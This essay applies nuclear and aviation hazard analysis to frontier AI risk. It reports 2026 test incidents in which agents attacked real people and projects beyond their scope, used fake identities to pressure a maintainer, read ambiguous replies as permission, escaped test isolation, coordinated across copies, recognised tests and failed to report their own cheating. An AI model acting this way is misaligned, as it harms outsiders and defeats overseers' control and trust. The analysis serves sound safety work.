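In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to an AI company's internal use of a model it doesn't fully trust, and found that the method can identify causes of harm that unstructured methods may miss. This is weaker evidence than a head-to-head comparison in which another team analyses the same system without STPA and misses those causes.

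He found that the developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way to search for hazards. He suggests using STPA to check the coverage of existing evaluations and emergency plans, and he thinks language models could do more of the work if the method is systematic.

Mylius cites a pilot study at Google which suggests that a first round of STPA need not be expensive. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of an online service and found defects that, if fixed earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study didn't concern frontier AI.

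### Questions the workshop left open

The 22 experts in Jackson and colleagues' workshop came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the report's authors had helped develop the methods under discussion, including SaferAI's and the PRA workbook, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

They reported that no objective criteria exist for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have long catalogued the steps of real attacks, and it is worse for loss of control, which has no past cases to start from. If analysts model 20 scenarios and miss an unknown number of others, the total risk from those 20 is a lower bound on the overall risk. They can still use it to see which safeguard helps most, but a regulator needs an upper bound to know whether the risk is below a threshold.

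The experts also couldn't settle on a way to test a model of disasters that haven't happened. They suggested testing parts of a model, for example by giving novice hackers access to an AI system and checking whether they succeed as often as the analysts predicted. Analysts can also vary uncertain inputs to see which ones change the answer. A stable answer shows that the model is consistent, but the model may still be wrong.

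Expert judgment fills many of the gaps, but few people know both AI and a field such as virology well enough to give useful estimates. Some teams have asked language models to answer as experts. This is cheap, and the models' answers sometimes correlate well with human ones, but it means using AI to estimate how dangerous AI is. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable, their estimates may become biased or strategic.

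The experts did largely agree that analysts should build several models and compare them. Two models' estimates of the expected damage may differ by a factor of 100 even though the same safeguard ranks first in both, and that ranking may be all a developer needs to decide what to do next. The experts also agreed that analysts should update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates.

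### Rules already adopted

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on scenarios. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks. They then write scenarios for each risk and use the scenarios to build risk models.

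The Code leaves the number of scenarios and the level of detail to the developer's judgment, provided they are appropriate. The modelling must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these and that experts disagree on what they are.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must explain why the tiers are suitable and allow a safety margin. The Code follows the hazard-based approach in naming four risks regardless of their likelihood. The tiers work like frequency cutoffs, except that they measure capability. Touzet and colleagues object to relying on capability alone because it is a source of risk and not the risk itself. The harm a capable model does also depends on who uses it and how well the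 targets defend themselves.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a minimum severity. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers must assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. "Plausibly" limits which risks they must consider, much as "credible" limited which accidents the AEC's reviewers considered, and someone still has to decide what it covers.

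OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, has an explicit test for deciding which risks the company tracks. A risk has to meet five conditions:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that tests of a model can show how close the danger is.
- It is severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
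- It is new, in that people couldn't already cause the same harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The first condition requires a mechanism but no estimate of frequency. The first and third conditions together resemble the maximum credible accident, although OpenAI doesn't assume that dealing with one severe case covers the milder ones. OpenAI's severity threshold is much higher than California's, so an AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would count under the state's law but not under OpenAI's standard.

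The measurability condition is harder to defend as a safety rule, because a danger is no smaller when nobody can test for it. An AI that deceives every camera is dangerous partly because ordinary tests would miss it. OpenAI can reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. It also kept a separate list of risks that don't meet all five conditions but deserve research, including models that hide their abilities during tests. The NRC treats some accidents beyond the design basis similarly.

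### Criticism of alignment safety cases

Some developers plan to justify their decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineers began using safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sample arguments for AI.

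Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that these alignment safety cases omit much of the method used in older industries. Engineers in those industries begin by identifying hazards, start the safety case early in the design, and maintain it until the system is retired. Alignment safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and typically argue that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

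They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One sample case goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although industries adopted safety cases partly for their flexibility.

Feakins and colleagues point out that researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation. If AI is too new for the methods behind that record, as an alignment researcher could argue, then they think the record can't justify safety cases for AI. This is a good argument against relying on the record, but it doesn't show that the tests are useless, and Feakins and colleagues accept that they could form an important part of a safety evaluation. Some alignment researchers have said that their approach could extend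 to training, or have discussed earlier stages of development, though Feakins and colleagues think they give too little detail.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to badly made safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". According to Mylius, Greenblatt also doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that give high assurance, because securing models and ruling out scheming are so hard.

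Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to introduce structured safety cases, also worry about complacency. They propose attaching doubts, which they call "defeaters", to any part of the argument. The developer must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They want the finished argument to be so strong that reviewers can't imagine new information that would change their judgment. This standard is nearly as demanding as Christiano's rule that nobody should be able to tell a plausible failure story.

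Even a well-made safety case may leave out scenarios. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to list every path to harm or estimate how likely each one is, and propose that risk models supply that evidence.

### Pressure on the thresholds

A developer that sets its own threshold may be tempted to raise it when a profitable model approaches it. Jackson and colleagues note that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems' risks as low. Critics made a similar complaint about the NRC's design basis threat.

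OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed for one such change. OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This is defensible, because one company's restraint may achieve little if the same capability is available elsewhere. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

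Freezing the thresholds would not be a good answer either, since developers chose them with little evidence and some are probably wrong. Developers can justify raising a threshold with new evidence that a capability does less harm than expected, but not with an approaching launch date.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested ways to make bad reasons harder to hide. Some wanted developers to build the first risk model, because developers know their systems best, and wanted outsiders with their own information to challenge it. Another suggestion was that the organisation that audits a developer should not also sell it services. Developers and evaluators might also need legal protection if they disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it, because otherwise they would have a reason to keep quiet.

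The participants also considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares independent models and reports on them together. They noted that governments have pressed the panel towards cautious conclusions, and that its reports have tended to understate the speed of climate change. An equivalent body for AI would face similar pressure from governments and from the companies whose models it assessed.

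## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Nuclear and aviation engineers wrote their scenario rules for machines that people had designed part by part, and they could correct the rules as operating records grew. AI developers understand their systems much less and have shorter records. They also had few measurements of how often an AI system goes beyond what its operators allow until tests in 2026 began to supply some.

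### What the AISI tests measured

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. They had been testing AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the task as breaking into a simulated computer network to find protected data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

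The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 44 clean runs are weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, we can be 95% confident only that the other five models, taken together, would do this in fewer than about 7% of runs. The ten bad runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

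The set-up made such behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and had given the agents internet access to download tools. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's limits to succeed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

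AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the filters off but this time entirely inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

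These figures are closer to a pump's chance of failing on demand than to a yearly frequency. They give the chance that an agent misbehaves once it has a difficult hacking task, suitable tools and no filters. To estimate a rate for public use, an analyst would also need to know how often ordinary users put an agent in a similar position, and how often the filters would then stop it. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

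The tests show that such behaviour can happen. AISI writes that this kind of deception in pursuit of a goal had been largely theoretical until recently, so a reviewer might once have dismissed it as not credible. A reviewer who now wants to exclude it for a particular product has to name what prevents it there, such as filters or easier tasks, and others can test whether that works. More serious stories still need their own evidence, because an agent deceiving a software maintainer to finish an exercise does not show that an agent would secretly gather resources for aims of its own.

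### Choosing a unit

Reactor analysts count accidents per reactor-year and aviation regulators count them per flight hour. An AI analyst could count them per action, per run, per year of service or per training run, and the choice can greatly change the resulting rate.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that should have been cut off from it. When the company searched its records for others, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a closer review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is about one incident in 2.3 million flagged transcripts. But all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If only 4,000 transcripts came from tests with that fault, the rate among them would be one in 1,000. This higher rate is more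 useful to someone deciding whether a faulty connection is dangerous, because the lower one describes the company's testing as a whole.

Other industries measure risk in units that suit their work. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer now at a non-profit that opposes building superintelligent AI, notes that risk assessors typically use yearly figures, while NASA limits the chance of killing the crew to 1 in 270 per mission. AI developers could likewise use a rate per run for an agent's everyday mistakes.

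A rate per run hides too much when the danger comes from training. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 produces a model that attacks outsiders in a tenth of its runs, and that all other models never do. The average is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per run.

The average would be the same if every model attacked once in 10,000 runs. But in the first case nearly every developer has a safe model and one has a model that attacks constantly. A useful rule would therefore need both the chance that training produces a dangerous model and the rate at which such a model attacks. Shlegeris makes a similar distinction when he discusses worst-case thinking. Testers can estimate the rate, but they have little hope of measuring the chance directly because companies train too few of the most capable models.

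### Limiting what a system can reach

Jackson and colleagues argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, while developers of general-purpose AI can't. This slightly overstates what nuclear engineers can do, since they overlooked the small leak that led to the core melting at Three Mile Island. But a reactor contains a known amount of fuel, which limits how much radioactive material can escape. Nobody knows of a similar limit on the plans a capable AI system might generate.

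A design basis built on experts' forecast of what 2026's AI models could do would have been out of date before the year ended. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a test that simulates a company network, and expected it to defeat every model released that year. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including that no security staff were defending the network and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results therefore don't show that these models can break into any well-defended company.

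Developers can respond by limiting where a system may work, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend this because people still understand so little about which abilities and tendencies lead an AI to escape control.

The designer of a reactor's containment assumes the core has already melted and asks whether the building will hold. OpenAI makes a similar assumption for Astra. It says its safeguards must deal with the model taking unauthorised action as well as with people misusing it, which in effect puts the model's own misconduct into the design basis.

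The approach depends on the barrier holding, and in July 2026 one failed. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities telling his staff to remember the event as "the first true AI safety incident".

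An analyst who took the isolation for granted would have listed only harms inside the test, such as a spoiled result. The analyst could have reasoned soundly about those harms and still missed the harm to Hugging Face. Similarly, the designers at Fukushima correctly judged that hydrogen couldn't burn inside the containment but misjudged where it would go. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and monitoring.

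The summer's other incidents had different causes. Anthropic's partner had connected a test to the internet by mistake, while AISI had provided a connection on purpose and assumed the agents would use it only to fetch tools. Isolation therefore needs its own failure analysis and a backup safeguard in case it fails. AISI's general security monitoring did not catch the behaviour until three days after it began. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent while a test is running.

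A containment building also has an advantage over a digital barrier, because steam doesn't search for weak points. If a building withstands a given pressure, engineers can expect it to do so again. A digital barrier that has held one model may have a gap that only a more capable model would find, so its designers have to specify how capable an adversary it must withstand, as the NRC does with its design basis threat.

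### New models and identical copies

Every training run can produce a system with new abilities and new faults, so one model's record may reveal little about another. Anthropic restarted the July exercise from a particular point in a transcript, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

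Aviation practice is to repeat the safety assessment whenever a design change could affect it. Boeing failed to raise the hazard rating of MCAS after expanding the program's powers. AISI made a similar mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

For AI, the reassessment would have to continue after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic reviewed an earlier Mythos model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. A developer can follow this advice, but a company racing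 to release its next model may not want to take the time.

Even with frequent reassessment, an AI model can't build up a record as a reactor design does. The world's 20,000 reactor-years of operation are informative partly because the main designs changed slowly. When a developer replaces a model every few months, much of the evidence about its behaviour soon describes a model nobody uses any more. Evidence about what surrounds the model lasts longer. For example, a rule that agents need a person's approval to make payments can stay in place through many models, and the rule's designers can learn from each attempt to get round it.

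Copies of one model have the opposite problem, since they are too much alike. Aircraft of one type also share design faults, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed, and regulators deal with this by grounding the whole fleet. If a model runs on the AI company's own computers, the company can correct or switch off every copy within hours, whereas an airline has to bring each aircraft into a hangar to fix it. But nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

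Copies of a faulty model pose a harder problem because they can fail at the same time and help each other do it. Two airliners with the same faulty software don't help each other fail, but AISI reports that one agent in its July tests publicly offered to work with others on the same task and left instructions for reusing its accounts. An engineer should therefore treat a thousand copies as one component when deciding whether a safeguard is independent. A second copy of the model watching the first adds some protection against random slips, but little against a flaw they share.

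### Systems that recognise a test

A pump behaves the same way on a test bench as in a power plant if the conditions match, but an AI model may behave differently during a test because it detects that it is being tested.

Engineers have also met products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. AI developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use, and OpenAI says it does so whenever Astra uses tools. Disguising a test is harder. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent confined to a test computer had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

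Recognising a test could distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it believes nobody will get hurt. AISI names this as the main limitation of its September figures. The second possibility would make the July results less alarming, so AISI checked it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its own work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried it out, or reasoned wrongly that the target was simulated. So believing it was in a test can't fully explain the July behaviour, at least in this model.

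Results can also depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, rates Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, reports that in one of OpenAI's tests Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse, at 29.2% to Sol's 6.3%. Both results may be correct, since the tasks were different. But defenders of PRA often say that its rankings are more trustworthy than its totals, and here even the ranking changed with the scenario. OpenAI now warns that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

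MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. If developers train a model until it passes every test for deception, they may teach it to be honest or to deceive without getting caught. The records would look better either way, but in the second case an evident failure would have become a hidden one. Asking the model may not reveal the problem, because AISI found that models did not reliably report their own cheating when asked. Maintenance crews look for hidden failures by running equipment that normally stands idle, but that equipment can't learn to pass the inspection the way a model might.

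### Accidents that allow no second attempt

Reactor designers learned from Three Mile Island because designers, regulators and other reactors remained afterwards. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could apply the lesson to the next one.

How strongly this objection applies depends on the scenario. Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They call an event a "deviation" if people can contain it fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control if it is permanent, as human extinction would be. Society can learn from deviations and bounded events, but not from strict loss of control.

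Developers may still get warnings of a permanent disaster, as the Browns Ferry fire was a warning of a core melt. The July incidents are precursors of this kind, but a precursor is useful only if somebody asks what stopped it from going further. AISI did, and concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The worst failures may also give no warning, particularly if a model behaves well until it has a real opportunity.

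MIRI's engineer applies the old reactor question to AI by looking for the credible scenario with the worst consequences. His industry counts an exploding chemical reactor as credible but not a meteor strike, and he counts human extinction from advanced AI as credible. He takes its likelihood from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% to 10%. He compares this with the threshold set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided during the Manhattan Project that he would leave if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

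The comparison is good evidence that a responsible person can set a risk limit without an accident record. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk from AI. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether burning nitrogen would sustain itself, whereas the survey collected opinions. The engineer also acknowledges that the survey's figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year. But the lack of a calculation doesn't help developers much, because if they can't estimate the risk, they can't show that it meets Compton's limit or even one a thousand times looser.

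### The comparison with the 1950s

Most of these objections compare AI with nuclear power as it is now, after decades of operation. Someone who favours a design basis for AI can reply that the fair comparison is with the 1950s, when the AEC's reviewers had almost no failure data. The reviewers still chose a severe accident that designs had to withstand, and the strong containment they required later protected the public at Three Mile Island.

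This is a good argument against making rules wait for data. In one respect AI developers are better placed than the AEC was. They can run the same dangerous scenario 122 times in a few days and read what the agent did at each step, whereas nobody could repeatedly melt down power reactors to study the results.

Early reactor designers had other advantages. They could work out how bad an accident could be without knowing how it might start, and they could build the plant far from a city in case they had designed for the wrong accident.

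Reactor engineers also had a way to learn what they didn't know. By 1975 Rasmussen's team could break a reactor down into pumps, valves and switches and count how often each kind had failed. The numbers inside a neural network don't correspond to parts with separate jobs and failure rates, so for most purposes an analyst has to treat the whole network as a single part that nobody understands well. More years of experience will produce more data about neural networks, but may not produce the breakdown into parts and failure rates that a fault tree requires.

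The nuclear industry drew up its first list of accidents to design against in the 1950s. It took more than twenty years, and the accident at Three Mile Island, for the industry to learn how much it had missed. AI developers who cite this precedent should expect equally large errors in their own first list and less time to find them.

Anyone who fully applies the reactor precedent to AI also has to accept its containment requirement. The AEC did not let applicants build without a containment by arguing that a melted core was unlikely. The equivalent for an AI agent is to assume that the model has already gone wrong and show that its permissions, its isolation and the people watching it would keep the harm small. That is possible for many uses today, but the restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more than they reduced a reactor's. A power plant far from a city can still supply the city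 with electricity, whereas an agent cut off from the internet and its users' files can't do much of the work people want it for.
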